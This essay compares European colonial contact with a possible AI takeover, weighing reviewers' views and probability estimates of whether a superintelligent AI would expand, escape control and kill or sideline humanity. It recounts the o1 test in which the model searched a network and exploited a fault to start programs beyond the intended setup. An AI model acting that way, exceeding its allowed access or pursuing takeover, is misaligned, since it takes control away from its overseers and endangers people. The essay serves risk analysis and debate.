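European contact was catastrophic in Mexico, Peru and Tasmania, but not everywhere. Japan traded with the Portuguese for about a century and then expelled them, and Siam, now Thailand, kept its independence by giving up territory and balancing Britain against France. Anyone who applies the catastrophic cases to AI has to explain what made them catastrophic and whether the same causes would be present with AI.

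Many of the deaths after European contact came from diseases that the colonisers had not meant to bring. People who meet an AI face no accident of that kind, but Greenblatt still expects side effects to be the main danger. Assuming that AIs have taken over, he puts the chance that industrial growth would kill everyone at about 15 per cent. He gives about 4 per cent to an AI that wants people dead or drastically altered, and about 5 per cent to the takeover itself if growth does not kill everyone first. The Spaniards could not have stopped smallpox even if they had wanted to, but a superintelligence could see industry warming the oceans and decide whether to let them boil, so the harm would depend far more on what it wanted than the epidemics depended on what the Spaniards wanted.

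The catastrophe continued because the newcomers kept wanting more land. Yudkowsky expects AIs to keep expanding too, since companies have a reason to build systems that do not give up. He cites a hacking test of OpenAI's o1 model in which the program o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start because of a fault in the test. o1 searched the network, found another fault that let it start programs itself, and started the broken one with a command that printed the answer. He argues that an easygoing AI that took a few gigawatts and stopped would be less profitable, so companies would go on to build one that wanted more. Similarly, a modest settlement in North America did not stop more settlers from coming.

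Grace doubts that the market favours driven AI to that extent. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in ways nobody foresaw, and customers may feel the same about AI. A system that worked hard at its job but ignored opportunities outside it could sell well. The o1 test does not settle the matter, because although the model departed from the expected method, it was still trying to get the answer it had been asked for.

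Colonised peoples also had little chance to prepare. Kraus objects that humanity has just as little in the Sable story, because the company does no real safety testing, governments have no meaningful AI rules, and nobody suspects that an AI caused the plague. He finds this implausible in a world that would already have seen job losses, deepfake scams and perhaps bioterrorism. The Hugging Face attack, which came after his review, was the kind of visible warning he had in mind. The attack does not show that people will respond well to such warnings, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that they will.

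The catastrophic precedents therefore apply best to an AI that keeps expanding, gives little weight to people's interests and has escaped its makers' control. They are weak evidence about any other AI.

### Whether the stronger side destroys the weaker

Reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* disagree more about what an AI would do after winning than about whether it could win, though Kraus doubts both steps of the argument. According to Collier, AI safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence would be capable of world domination and inclined towards it, but the claim that this would lead to extinction is "more controversial". Yudkowsky and Soares treat extinction as close to self-evident. They answer five reasons for hope, including that people might be useful to an AI, or good trading partners, or good pets. Collier finds some of their answers convincing. Her main complaint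 is that they could have given all of these answers in 2008, before anyone had seen what AI trained on human writing was like.

The review in Transformer accepts that an AI's goals could differ greatly from people's but finds no good argument that it would therefore exterminate them. The reviewer notes that humans keep monkeys around, even though getting rid of them might serve human aims better. A reader answered that human activity endangers more than half of all primate species, because people have valued timber and farmland more than monkeys. Most of the harm has come from people who had nothing against monkeys. An AI with the same attitude to people might leave some of us in reserves, but it would probably take most of the Earth first.

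Alexander puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 25 per cent. He also describes a milder possibility, in which humanity gradually fades into the background as kings and nobles did in the modern era. This precedent is much gentler than the colonial ones, since many nobles kept their houses and some of their money. But the law protected their property, and the people around them had often grown up deferring to them. Even so, the Russian imperial family was killed. Whether the milder outcome is possible may depend on how quickly AI improves. Alexander prefers stories in which AIs improve over years and people hand them the economy because it makes economic sense. He does not understand why Yudkowsky and Soares expect one system to go from harmless to unstoppable too fast for anyone to notice.

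Among the other reviewers, one would change the book's title only by adding "probably" before "dies". At the other end of the range, another put the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at 2.6 per cent and still called that insanely high. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano took a position between them. He thought it was reasonable to expect billions of deaths if AI took over, with a probability nearer to 50 per cent than to 99. He also complained that Soares had explained badly why the probability was nearer to 50 per cent than to 1.

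These numbers may matter less than the argument over them suggests. Greenblatt thinks that someone who expects a takeover to kill a quarter of humanity should act much like someone who expects it to kill nine in ten, because even the survivors would have lost control of the future. Collier argues that the details matter, because a sudden, unstoppable AI would call for different research and laws than several slowly improving AIs would. Both can be right, since Greenblatt is writing about what would follow a takeover and Collier mostly about how one would happen.

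The forecast would matter more to people already in a conflict with an AI. Those who expected it to kill everyone would have nothing to lose by fighting, but those who expected something like a reservation might accept its terms, as many colonised peoples accepted terms their conquerors later broke.
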